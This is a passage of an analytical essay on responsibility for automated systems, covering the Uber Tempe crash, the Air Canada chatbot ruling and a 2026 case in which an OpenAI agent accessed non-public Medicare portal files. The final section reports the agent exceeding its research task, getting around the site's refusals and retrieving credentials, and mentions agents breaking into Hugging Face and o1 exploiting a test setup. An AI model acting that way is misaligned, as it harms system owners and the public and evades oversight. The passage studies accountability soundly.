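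Uber had also limited how the car could brake. If preventing a collision would take braking harder than about 0.7 g, or a very abrupt increase in braking, the software did nothing for one second. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it to prevent false alarms from making the cars brake violently. The pause also gave the operator a chance to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. When it ended, the car would brake firmly only if that would avoid the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

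The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. They switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber solved both problems within nine months of the crash.

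### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, one operator in each Uber test car watched the road while another sat alongside and noted anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then simplified the note-taking with a tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more test cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

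Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the fatal trip, and while the car was moving she looked down 34% of the time, towards the place where the NTSB concluded she had put her phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road. She told investigators she was attending to the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not touched it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

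Uber banned operators from using phones and filmed them, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Over about ten months, the checks they did make caught 18 operators breaking the rule. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked Vasquez's footage. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager.

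The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system. It found that Uber contributed by assessing risk poorly, supervising operators weakly and failing to guard against their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing causes.

### Who was punished

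Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, which carries at least a year in prison, but agreed to a lesser charge of endangerment. She pleaded guilty to that charge in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). ABC15 reported that the charge could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney who reviewed the case against Uber, announced that she had found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state.

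The car had agency in the thin sense, since it pursued a route by steering, accelerating and braking, although Uber had restricted what it could do in an emergency. It also had a great deal of autonomy, since it had been driving for 19 minutes without any involvement from Vasquez and did not need her approval for anything. In Feng and colleagues' terms, she was close to an observer, except that she had a full set of controls instead of an off-switch. Touching the brake or the wheel would have given her control immediately.

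Causal responsibility for the death was widely shared, because an attentive operator would probably have prevented it, and so would Volvo's automatic braking. But Vasquez alone was prosecuted and held criminally liable. Only people at Uber could explain why the car had delayed braking, and they explained it to the NTSB, which can question a company and publish its conclusions but cannot punish it. Federal law also bars the use of the agency's reports in lawsuits for damages. So Uber did most of the explaining that accountability in Bovens's sense requires, while Vasquez faced the gravest consequences.

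### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can absorb the blame in a similar way, which protects the technology's reputation. Her term applies when people wrongly attribute responsibility to someone who had only limited control over what the system did, even if nobody planned for this to happen.

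One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot disengaged, leaving control to pilots who were far more used to monitoring the aircraft than flying it. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. American headlines focused on the pilots' mistakes. But Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. The controls also let one pilot push forward while the other pulled back, without either knowing.

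Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. People blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. She infers from the comparison that a moral crumple zone is most likely when an accident is widely publicized before anyone has investigated it. The Therac-25 accidents came to light slowly, after months of inquiry. A crumple zone is also more likely if the operator had some sign of trouble and so appears to have had a chance to act. The Therac-25 technicians had no way of knowing that anything was wrong. In most such cases, the machine also worked as its designers intended. The Therac-25's software malfunctioned, but the autopilot on Flight 447 handed over control as designed, so only the pilots seemed to have failed.

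The Tempe crash meets these conditions well. Television stations repeatedly showed footage of Vasquez glancing down and then gasping, and within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault. The car's records showed no sensor or system failure, and the braking followed Uber's rules exactly.

But Elish's definition fits Vasquez less well, because Vasquez had little control over the software but enough control over the car to stop it. The pilots of Flight 447 misread a confusing emergency, while Vasquez was not looking at the road. Elish wrote before the NTSB's final report, when it was still uncertain whether Vasquez had been looking at the tablet or her phone. Elish also relied mostly on news coverage and official reports, and it took experiments to test how people divide blame between a person and a machine.

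### Watching a system that seldom fails

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why jobs like Vasquez's are hard. Designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, but they leave people the parts they don't know how to automate. People mainly have to notice when the automation goes wrong and then take over, and they are bad at both. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching something for much more than half an hour if very little happens, and people get out of practice at the task. A more reliable system gives its operator less practice and less reason to look, so Bainbridge thought the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training.

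Later research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has had similar results. People are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". A second operator might have seen Herzberg, and would probably have said something about Vasquez's phone use.

This only partly explains Vasquez's inattention. The show began streaming at 9.16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road, so her attention did not simply fade during the drive. She may have learned from 73 earlier runs that she didn't need to watch the road, but she could have resisted that habit.

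There is a strong case for blaming her. She had accepted a job whose main duty was to watch the road. Uber had trained her for three weeks and forbidden her to use a phone. Her view was clear, and investigators found no evidence that she was tired. A police expert who examined her at the scene saw no reason to test her for alcohol or drugs. The difficulty of staying alert might excuse a lapse of a few seconds, but it does not excuse putting on a television show before setting off. If anything, someone who knows that her attention will drift has more reason to avoid distractions.

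This argument shows that Vasquez was to blame, but not that she alone was. It relies on what she could have done before the emergency, so it also applies to Uber's managers, who could have watched more of the footage or put the second operator back. They knew that the rule was not enough because they had caught 18 operators using phones. "Moral crumple zone" fairly describes what happened if it means that Vasquez absorbed other people's share of the blame as well as her own. If it means that she did nothing wrong, it is unfair to Herzberg, and probably to the many operators who did watch the road.

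### Meaningful human control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, published less than three weeks before the crash, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the control that people need over a machine to remain responsible for it. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners demanded such control without agreeing on what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start by observing that being present and able to intervene is not enough, because a person may be able to influence only the less important parts of a process, or may press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

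Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of ordinary action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Roughly, a person has the control that responsibility requires if she acts from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that she has accepted as her own. A driver who would brake if a child ran out has this control even when no child does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to actions that people carry out through machines, and arrive at two conditions, tracking and tracing.

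The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, explain that a system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Tracking is broader than direct control, since a system might track people's reasons well while nobody is steering it.

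The most relevant reason at Tempe was that the car should not hit anyone. Vasquez could have made the car respond to this reason by braking, but only if she was watching the road. The engineers wanted the car to avoid both collisions and needless hard braking. Their software served the second aim so thoroughly that a woman in the road barely changed the car's behaviour until the last 1.5 seconds. The managers presumably wanted to protect the public too, but this had little effect on how many people they put in the car or how often anyone checked on them. Their wish to run more cars did affect these decisions, but it is not the kind of moral reason the condition concerns.

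The *tracing* condition requires that what the system does can be traced to at least one person involved in designing or operating it. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and why others might hold her responsible for it. Vasquez understood that the software was experimental and that she was the backup. It is less clear that she knew the car would delay braking for a second without alerting her. The engineers who designed this delay knew about it, but supervising operators was not their job. Uber's managers were in the best position to see the whole problem, because they were in charge of a car that relied on its operator in an emergency, and they had evidence that operators used their phones. There was therefore no responsibility gap in the strict sense, since responsibility can be traced to Vasquez and also to the managers, although no court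 tried them.

The tracing condition would be dangerous by itself because it requires only one suitable person. A company could try to satisfy it by training someone, putting her in the driver's seat and telling her that she is responsible for everything, which would be likely to create a moral crumple zone. The tracking condition helps to prevent this because it requires the car to respond to pedestrians, and telling the operator that she is responsible doesn't make it do so.

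### Approving an AI agent's steps

An AI agent usually waits for a person to approve its actions, so an approver has more time than Vasquez did. An approver who clicks "yes" without reading the request can't plead that she had only two seconds. She might still have an excuse if the request showed a command without explaining what it would do, or if it was the sixtieth she had seen that day. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss argue that oversight is meaningful only if the person has the information, authority and time to stop an action before it does harm. Many approvers have the authority but lack the information, or get so many requests that they run out of time.

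Some evidence suggests that approval becomes a formality as people get used to an agent. In Anthropic's 2026 figures, experienced users of its coding agent waive approvals about twice as often as new users. These figures show people giving up approval, but they don't measure how carefully people read the requests they still get. The pattern is what one would expect if most requests turn out to be harmless, and Bainbridge's argument suggests that people who still approve each step will read the requests less carefully too.

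Baum and colleagues argue that even a perfectly attentive person should not aim to approve every step. Their example is an AI agent that handles a research leader's correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed each one, there would be little point in having the agent, but if she looked only at overall patterns, she would notice some kinds of harm too late. They propose that she do most of her supervising before and after the agent works. She would first write down its rules, its limits and when it must stop and ask. For instance, she might let it decline routine invitations but require it to check with her before it tells a journalist about unpublished results. Afterwards she would inspect what it did and revise the rules. The paper makes a philosophical argument and does not test the method, so it is unclear whether people would inspect the records any more carefully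 than they read approval requests.

Baum and colleagues also hold that the person who sets up an agent in this way must answer for what it does even if she is not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. That is reasonable for the research leader, who chose the agent and wrote its rules. It would be much harsher on an employee who only clicks "approve" on requests from an agent that somebody else configured. Her position is closer to Vasquez's, and in one way worse, because Uber's camera could show whether an operator was watching, while an approval log records the same click under her name whether or not she read the request.

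An employer who wants approvals to work as a safeguard therefore has to check whether people are reading the requests. The employer could occasionally insert a request that ought to be refused, as airports test screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans. The employer could also ask for approval less often, and only for steps whose consequences the approver can judge. If the employer does neither, the employee should say in writing which requests she cannot assess, preferably before approving one causes harm.

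## Air Canada's chatbot, 2024: whether an AI system can be the one who answers

At Tempe, prosecutors charged the person nearest to the machine and did not charge the company. A company might also try to shift responsibility onto the machine. Many people believe Air Canada tried this in a small-claims case about a bereavement fare, which the airline lost in February 2024.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to a screenshot quoted in the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who needed to travel immediately, or had "already travelled", could claim the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement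 fares" in the reply linked to another page on the site, where the airline stated that it did not accept such requests after the trip.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about 1,640 Canadian dollars and applied for the refund within a week. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare was about $380 each way. When Moffatt later sent the airline the screenshot, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay the refund.

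### What the tribunal decided

Moffatt had to prove five things to establish negligent misrepresentation: that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, found that Moffatt had proved all five. Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

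Rivers held Air Canada liable for its own failure to take reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He did not treat the chatbot as an employee for whose wrongs the airline was liable. He described it as "just a part of Air Canada's website" and thought it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. He therefore didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was an agent in any sense, and he could hardly have done so, since Air Canada gave him no information about what kind of chatbot it was.

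### Whose words "separate legal entity" were

The claim that Air Canada's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, is Rivers's wording of the airline's argument. He recorded Air Canada as arguing that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", and noted that it did not explain why. He then wrote that "in effect" the airline was suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". Law firms and journalists often report that Air Canada said this itself. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's summary, and Collard (2026), in *AI acts like an employee*, both present it as the airline's defence.

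The argument the tribunal member recorded is broader than his paraphrase, and in some ways stranger. It covers people as well as chatbots, so it would also have excused the airline for anything its staff said on the phone. "Agents, servants, or representatives" sounds like contract language, and Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms, though it never submitted the relevant part. It may simply have had a general exclusion of liability in mind.

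It is also unclear whether a lawyer wrote the argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Daly, 2024), an email discussion among private-law scholars, Paul Daly points out that an employee represented the airline and that this tribunal generally does not allow lawyers to represent the parties. The case is therefore poor evidence that a large company seriously believed its chatbot could answer for itself. But some philosophers and AI researchers defend versions of that idea, and they usually start from the example of companies.

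### How a company can be responsible

Moffatt did not have to find out which employee had set up the chatbot or failed to test it. The company had to answer for the chatbot, although it has no body and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, extends to AI systems a theory of organisations that he developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. On this theory, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and it can act on both. Economists explain what firms do by crediting them with goals and information. List argues that if we cannot explain a firm's behaviour otherwise, we have a provisional reason to think it really has those goals. The pedestrians on a street at any moment are not an agent, because crediting them with a shared goal explains nothing.

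A company's decision can also differ from the views of everyone in it. Suppose an airline will launch a chatbot only if it is accurate, lawful and secure, and three managers vote on each point separately. Each manager doubts a different point and accepts the other two. Every point then passes by two votes to one, so the airline launches a chatbot that all three managers oppose. List cites formal results about voting to show that a group's attitudes need not match its members' in any simple way. The managers may be to blame for accepting such a procedure, but none of them favoured the launch.

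If only individuals can be responsible, some harms seem to have too little responsibility attached to them. List uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but nobody bore legal responsibility in proportion to the disaster. *Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) argues that recognising organisations as responsible in their own right supports corporate liability, including criminal liability.

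List argues that an entity is fit to be held responsible only if it meets the usual conditions of knowledge and control and is also a moral agent, able to judge what is right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgements. Being an agent is not enough, since a dog can pursue a goal. A well-organised company can make such judgements and act on them through compliance departments, ethics committees and similar procedures. Pettit calls such a company "conversable", meaning that people can challenge it with reasons and it can answer with reasons. Air Canada showed some of this ability when its representative read the screenshot and conceded that the chatbot had been misleading.

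The philosopher Manuel Velasquez rejects this approach. As Fourie (2026) explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Velasquez holds that a company's actions always originate in its members, and that a company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. We may attribute intentions to it by analogy with people, or because the law requires us to treat it as if it had them. If he is right, it is doubtful that a company can be *morally* responsible, but a court can still order it to pay.

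### Which of the conditions an AI agent meets

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, plausibly met List's conditions for intentional agency when it deleted and recreated a live system. It had some representation of the system and a goal the engineers had given it, and it acted on both. Critics such as Hattiangadi would deny that Kiro had beliefs or desires, but they would need to explain why the ferry company had them.

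Fitness to be held responsible is much harder to establish. List wrote in 2021 that there was still a big gap between AI systems' goal-directed behaviour and moral agency, although he saw no reason in principle why they could not close it. Chatbots have since become good at discussing moral questions. A user can ask a current model whether it is fair to charge a grieving customer full price, object to its answer and get a sensible reply. That looks like conversability, but moral agency also requires the system to act on its judgements, and a fluent answer about fairness is weak evidence that it will. The system's knowledge depends on what the operator lets it see, and its control is partial because the operator chooses its instructions and can change them at any time.

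List compares the people who build an AI system to parents, who helped shape their adult child but are not normally responsible for what she does. This comparison understates the responsibility of operators, who, unlike parents, can rewrite the system's instructions overnight, run a thousand copies of it and keep what it earns.

A company's conversability also depends on the people in it. Its ethics committee consists of people who already understand reasons, and a fine hurts shareholders and worries managers, who can then change how the company behaves. List acknowledges this but thinks a different mechanism could serve the same function in software. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) concludes that companies and AI agents differ too much for one to be a model for the other. Software might one day have the kind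 of mechanism List describes, but he doesn't identify one that already works.

His practical proposal doesn't require one. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible or a legal representative takes full responsibility for it. Where neither is realistic, he suggests strict liability, under which the owner or operator pays for harm without proof of fault. Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects that requiring "moral" AI asks too much, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality. Da Silva adds that agreements to transfer liability can work only by relying on ordinary rules about group responsibility, so they need no special rule for AI.

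### Legal agency without moral agency

Fourie tries to separate the legal question from the moral one. He classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), its mode (individual or collective) and its locus (human or non-human), which gives eight combinations.

| Combination | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who can be blamed | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
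| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues and is sued | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people held liable for reparations | Contested |
| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation with moral duties of its own | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system with legal duties | Controversial |
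| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that can be blamed | Controversial |

Legal agency in this scheme is a legal person's ability to create, change or end rights and duties by acting, which is more than the capacity to pursue a goal. Legal personhood is the more basic status of being able to hold rights and duties. A newborn baby, for example, is a legal person who can inherit a house but cannot sell it. The corporation in the table has legal agency even though its moral agency is unsettled, so an AI system could in principle have legal agency too. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is a moral agent, and he would add legal agency for AI only in addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers.

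Fourie thinks this extra layer may become necessary when people cannot trace a system's behaviour to a particular human decision. *Moffatt* gives some reason to doubt this. Rivers did not need to identify anyone at Air Canada who had decided to offer refunds after travel, because the company had failed to take care. Fourie could reply that some company will one day take every reasonable precaution and its system will do harm anyway. Strict liability would still cover that case, but it is harder to say whether anyone is *morally* responsible for an act that nobody foresaw.

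### The case for limited legal personhood

In a February 2017 resolution, the European Parliament (2017) asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for damage caused by robots. The best-known option was to give the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good the damage they cause. The other options included compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register linking each robot to its fund. Parliament also stated that, for the time being, a human had to be responsible.

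Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) make a fuller case in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can separate and assign as it finds useful. An AI system could then be sued and penalized without having a vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it is conscious. Their precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies.

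Leibo and colleagues rely most on the example of an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there may be no human or company to sue. They would have such agents register, so that a court could take the registration away. For agents that do have owners, they borrow from Roman law, which let a slave owner set aside a fund, the *peculium*, for a slave to trade with and limited the owner's liability to the value of that fund. A modern version would require an AI agent to have capital or insurance against the damage it might do.

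### The case against

If Rivers had decided that Air Canada's chatbot was responsible for its own words, Moffatt would have won a judgment against something that had no money to pay it. Giving the chatbot a fund would help only up to the size of the fund. A $500 fund would have left Moffatt $150.88 short on the damages alone. Companies already use thinly funded subsidiaries to keep risks away from their main assets, and an AI "person" would be cheaper to set up than a subsidiary. A regulator could require a large enough fund, but it could just as well require the owner to buy insurance, which would not involve making the AI a legal person.

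AI systems are also hard to punish. Leibo and colleagues concede that an AI system without property has nothing to lose, and cite an argument that giving it property would make deterrence possible. That follows only if the prospect of losing the property changes what the system does, which it won't if the system's goals have nothing to do with the property. They also point out that a penalised agent could copy itself and return with new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company sometimes start another to escape its debts. Their remedies, such as permanent identities and records of which agent created which, would need registrars and enforcement that do not yet exist at scale.

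Critics of the European proposal thought its purpose was to let manufacturers escape responsibility for their machines, and List quotes one of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey. List answers that legal personhood for AI would not excuse the people behind a system, any more than corporate personhood excuses directors. He is right about directors who do wrong themselves. But shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, however large the company's debts, and an AI system's owner might hope for the same protection. Some legislatures have barred a simpler way to avoid responsibility, the defence that an AI system acted on its own.

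For a system with a known owner, then, personhood adds little to what strict liability and insurance would provide, and it could leave victims worse off. The case for personhood is stronger when an agent has no owner. Leibo and colleagues expect such agents to become common, but that is a prediction. A court might also be able to freeze such an agent's account without calling it a person. They could fairly reply that the power to seize an agent's assets is already part of the bundle that makes up personhood.

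### Later rulings on chatbots

*Moffatt* settled much less than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that a tribunal, not a court, decided the case, and that no court has to follow the decision. Steve Hedley, who started the email discussion among private-law scholars, thought the tribunal's analysis was superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental development because earlier cases had dealt with liability for pre-programmed tools.

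In 2026 a higher court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany, reached a similar result in a case about misrepresentations by a chatbot on a medical practice's website. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party and held the business liable. That defence is much closer to a claim that the chatbot was someone else than anything in Air Canada's recorded argument.

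In China, the Hangzhou Internet Court also refused to treat an AI system as a legal person, but there the company won. A user named Liang had asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000. Court says it doesn't have to pay* reports that when he challenged the chatbot, it promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and advised him to sue. He sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and the judgment is now final. The law firm Gowling WLG explains that, in the court's view, an AI system cannot act as anyone's agent or representative, so the chatbot's promise did not express the developer's intent. CADE's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors* reports that the developer would have been liable for the false information only if Liang had shown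 fault and actual damage.

Moffatt was buying a ticket from the company whose policy the chatbot misdescribed, and could show a loss, whereas Liang was using a general tool to ask about a university its provider did not run. Rivers compensated Moffatt for relying on a careless statement. He did not hold Air Canada to the chatbot's offer as a promise either, although the sum was close to the discount offered.

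All three rulings concern statements by chatbots. If an AI agent could issue refunds or sign contracts, courts would also have to decide whether a deal outside its instructions binds the company. A customer who makes and pays for such a deal on the company's own website could argue that the company had made the agent appear to have authority, as can happen with a human employee. The Hangzhou court's view that an AI system cannot represent anyone would count against the customer, unless the court hearing the case treated the agent as a tool the company itself had used to make the offer.

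## OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal, 2026: an action that nobody ordered

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI had set to research Australia's spending on skin medicines opened non-public files on a government website. Nobody had told it to do that. It went well beyond its task, unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which was doing its job, though badly, when it misled Jake Moffatt. OpenAI says it learned of the intrusion only in August.

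For more than 20 years, philosophers have argued over whether machines that learn can do harm for which no one is responsible. Tempe was not such a case, because the operator in the car and the managers who put her there both contributed to what went wrong. In the Australian case, as far as anyone has reported, no one was watching the agent.

### From June to November 2026

The agent ran on an experimental model that OpenAI used only internally and that did not have all the safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company trains its models on research questions from many subjects and wants them to answer from published statistics. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the question in this case was about government spending per person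 on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, puts the intrusion at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then moved to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The website refused some of its requests, but the agent got around the refusals. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent reached any individual's medical records.

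In July many OpenAI agents worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then searched the records of earlier runs for similar behaviour. Its security staff had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August. On 10 September they emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the intrusion on 24 September. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* quotes him as saying, "Our response here was not good enough."

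Most of what outsiders know about the agent's conduct comes from OpenAI, and the company's account has changed. In the September email it reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it listed credentials among the things the agent had retrieved. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, at first described OpenAI's visits to three other agencies' websites as "entirely normal", but OpenAI later disclosed that its model had received operational logs and settings from one of those agencies, a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales.

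The government's own investigation might settle what happened, but on 10 November the government published only the 18 recommendations of a rapid review and withheld the report. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the government accepted all 18 and that Albanese suggested it withheld the rest for national security reasons.

### Who could have known, who could have stopped it and who had to answer

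OpenAI had some warning that a model with no permitted way to reach its goal might find one that nobody intended. The 2024 system card (a published safety report) for its o1 model describes a hacking exercise in which the target failed to start. The model found a mistake in the setup of the testing environment and used it to get the answer another way. However, o1 did not break into a stranger's website, and in June 2026 the incident that prompted OpenAI's search had not yet happened.

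OpenAI could also have restricted what the agent could reach, or watched for signs of trouble. It has since done more of both. Kwon told the inquiry that an alarm now goes off if a model in training interacts with the internet in a way it shouldn't, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. The alarm did not prevent another hack, but it shortened the delay in reporting it, and OpenAI told the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

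Services Australia might have stopped the agent with a better-protected website. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated legacy system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved. According to the government's Protective Security Policy Framework, frontier AI worsens the risks from such systems. In 2024 auditors found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", as Information Age's *Govt agencies unprepared for significant cyber incident* reported. Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Just as a weak lock doesn't make a householder responsible for a burglary, these failings in guarding data don't make the agency responsible for what the agent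 did.

The head of the inquiry called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear (AsiaOne, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman declined and sent Kwon. The government also had to explain itself to some extent, tabling almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator asked for them. No junior employee has publicly taken the blame. Elish's moral crumple zone requires a person close enough to the machine to take the blame for the company, and there was no such person here.

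No one has faced charges either. The Australian Federal Police said in November that they had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, which is little evidence either way about whether anyone committed one. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reported that Marles said in September the incident "definitely does raise questions" about whether someone had broken the law. But Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person who intended the access and knew it was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI seems to fit that description. The criminal law may therefore not cover the incident, even if someone is morally responsible for it.

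### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He observed that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine answers for defects and the operator answers for misuse. A machine that learns keeps changing with experience, so at some point neither of them can predict or control what it does, and Matthias argued that holding them responsible for it would be unjust. He thought society had to choose between giving up such machines and accepting that nobody would be responsible for some of their actions.

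Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and asked whether the programmers, the commanding officer or the aircraft itself could be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and blaming them for its choices would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do. The officer did not choose the target. Nobody can punish the aircraft for choosing it, because the aircraft cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such weapons, since fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

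Applied to an AI agent, their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent did something that would be wrong if a person did it.
2. People are morally responsible for an outcome only if they could control it and could foresee it.
3. The people who built the agent could neither control nor foresee what it did, because it learned its behaviour and did not follow rules that they wrote.
4. The people who put the agent to work could neither control nor foresee it.
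5. The agent itself cannot be morally responsible.
6. Nobody else is responsible.
7. Therefore, something wrong happened and nobody is responsible for it.

### The premises and the Medicare case

Premise 1 holds, although the damage seems to have been small and Albanese called the direct implications minor. If a human researcher had bypassed a government website's refusals in order to finish a report on skin medicines, most people would think she had done wrong, even if she found only totals.

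Premise 5 is also reasonable, for the reasons discussed in the case of Air Canada's chatbot. Albanese's statement that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" would be a criticism of character if it were about a person, but here it only describes what happened.

The argument usually distinguishes builders from users, because a manufacturer sells a machine to an army or a hospital that did not design it. OpenAI built and deployed this agent itself, without a customer. Premise 4 therefore adds nothing to premise 3 here, and the company cannot say that somebody else misused its product.

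Whether premise 3 is true depends on what "foresee" means. Nobody could have predicted that this agent would open those files on that morning, but responsibility rarely requires so much detail. The owner of a dog that has bitten two people can be responsible for the next bite without knowing which postman it will bite. Premise 2 is false if it requires people to foresee the exact event, because it would then excuse the dog's owner and almost every careless driver. It is plausible if it requires them to foresee only the kind of event, but then premise 3 looks false, because two years earlier OpenAI had described a model finding an unintended route to an answer.

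The same is true of control. No one at OpenAI could have stopped the agent during the hour it spent on the portal, but people there had decided that it could use the live internet and which safeguards it would run without. No one could have read every step either, since OpenAI's later review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". But people can set limits for a billion runs without reading them, and Baum and colleagues recommend roughly this approach for a single agent handling a research leader's email.

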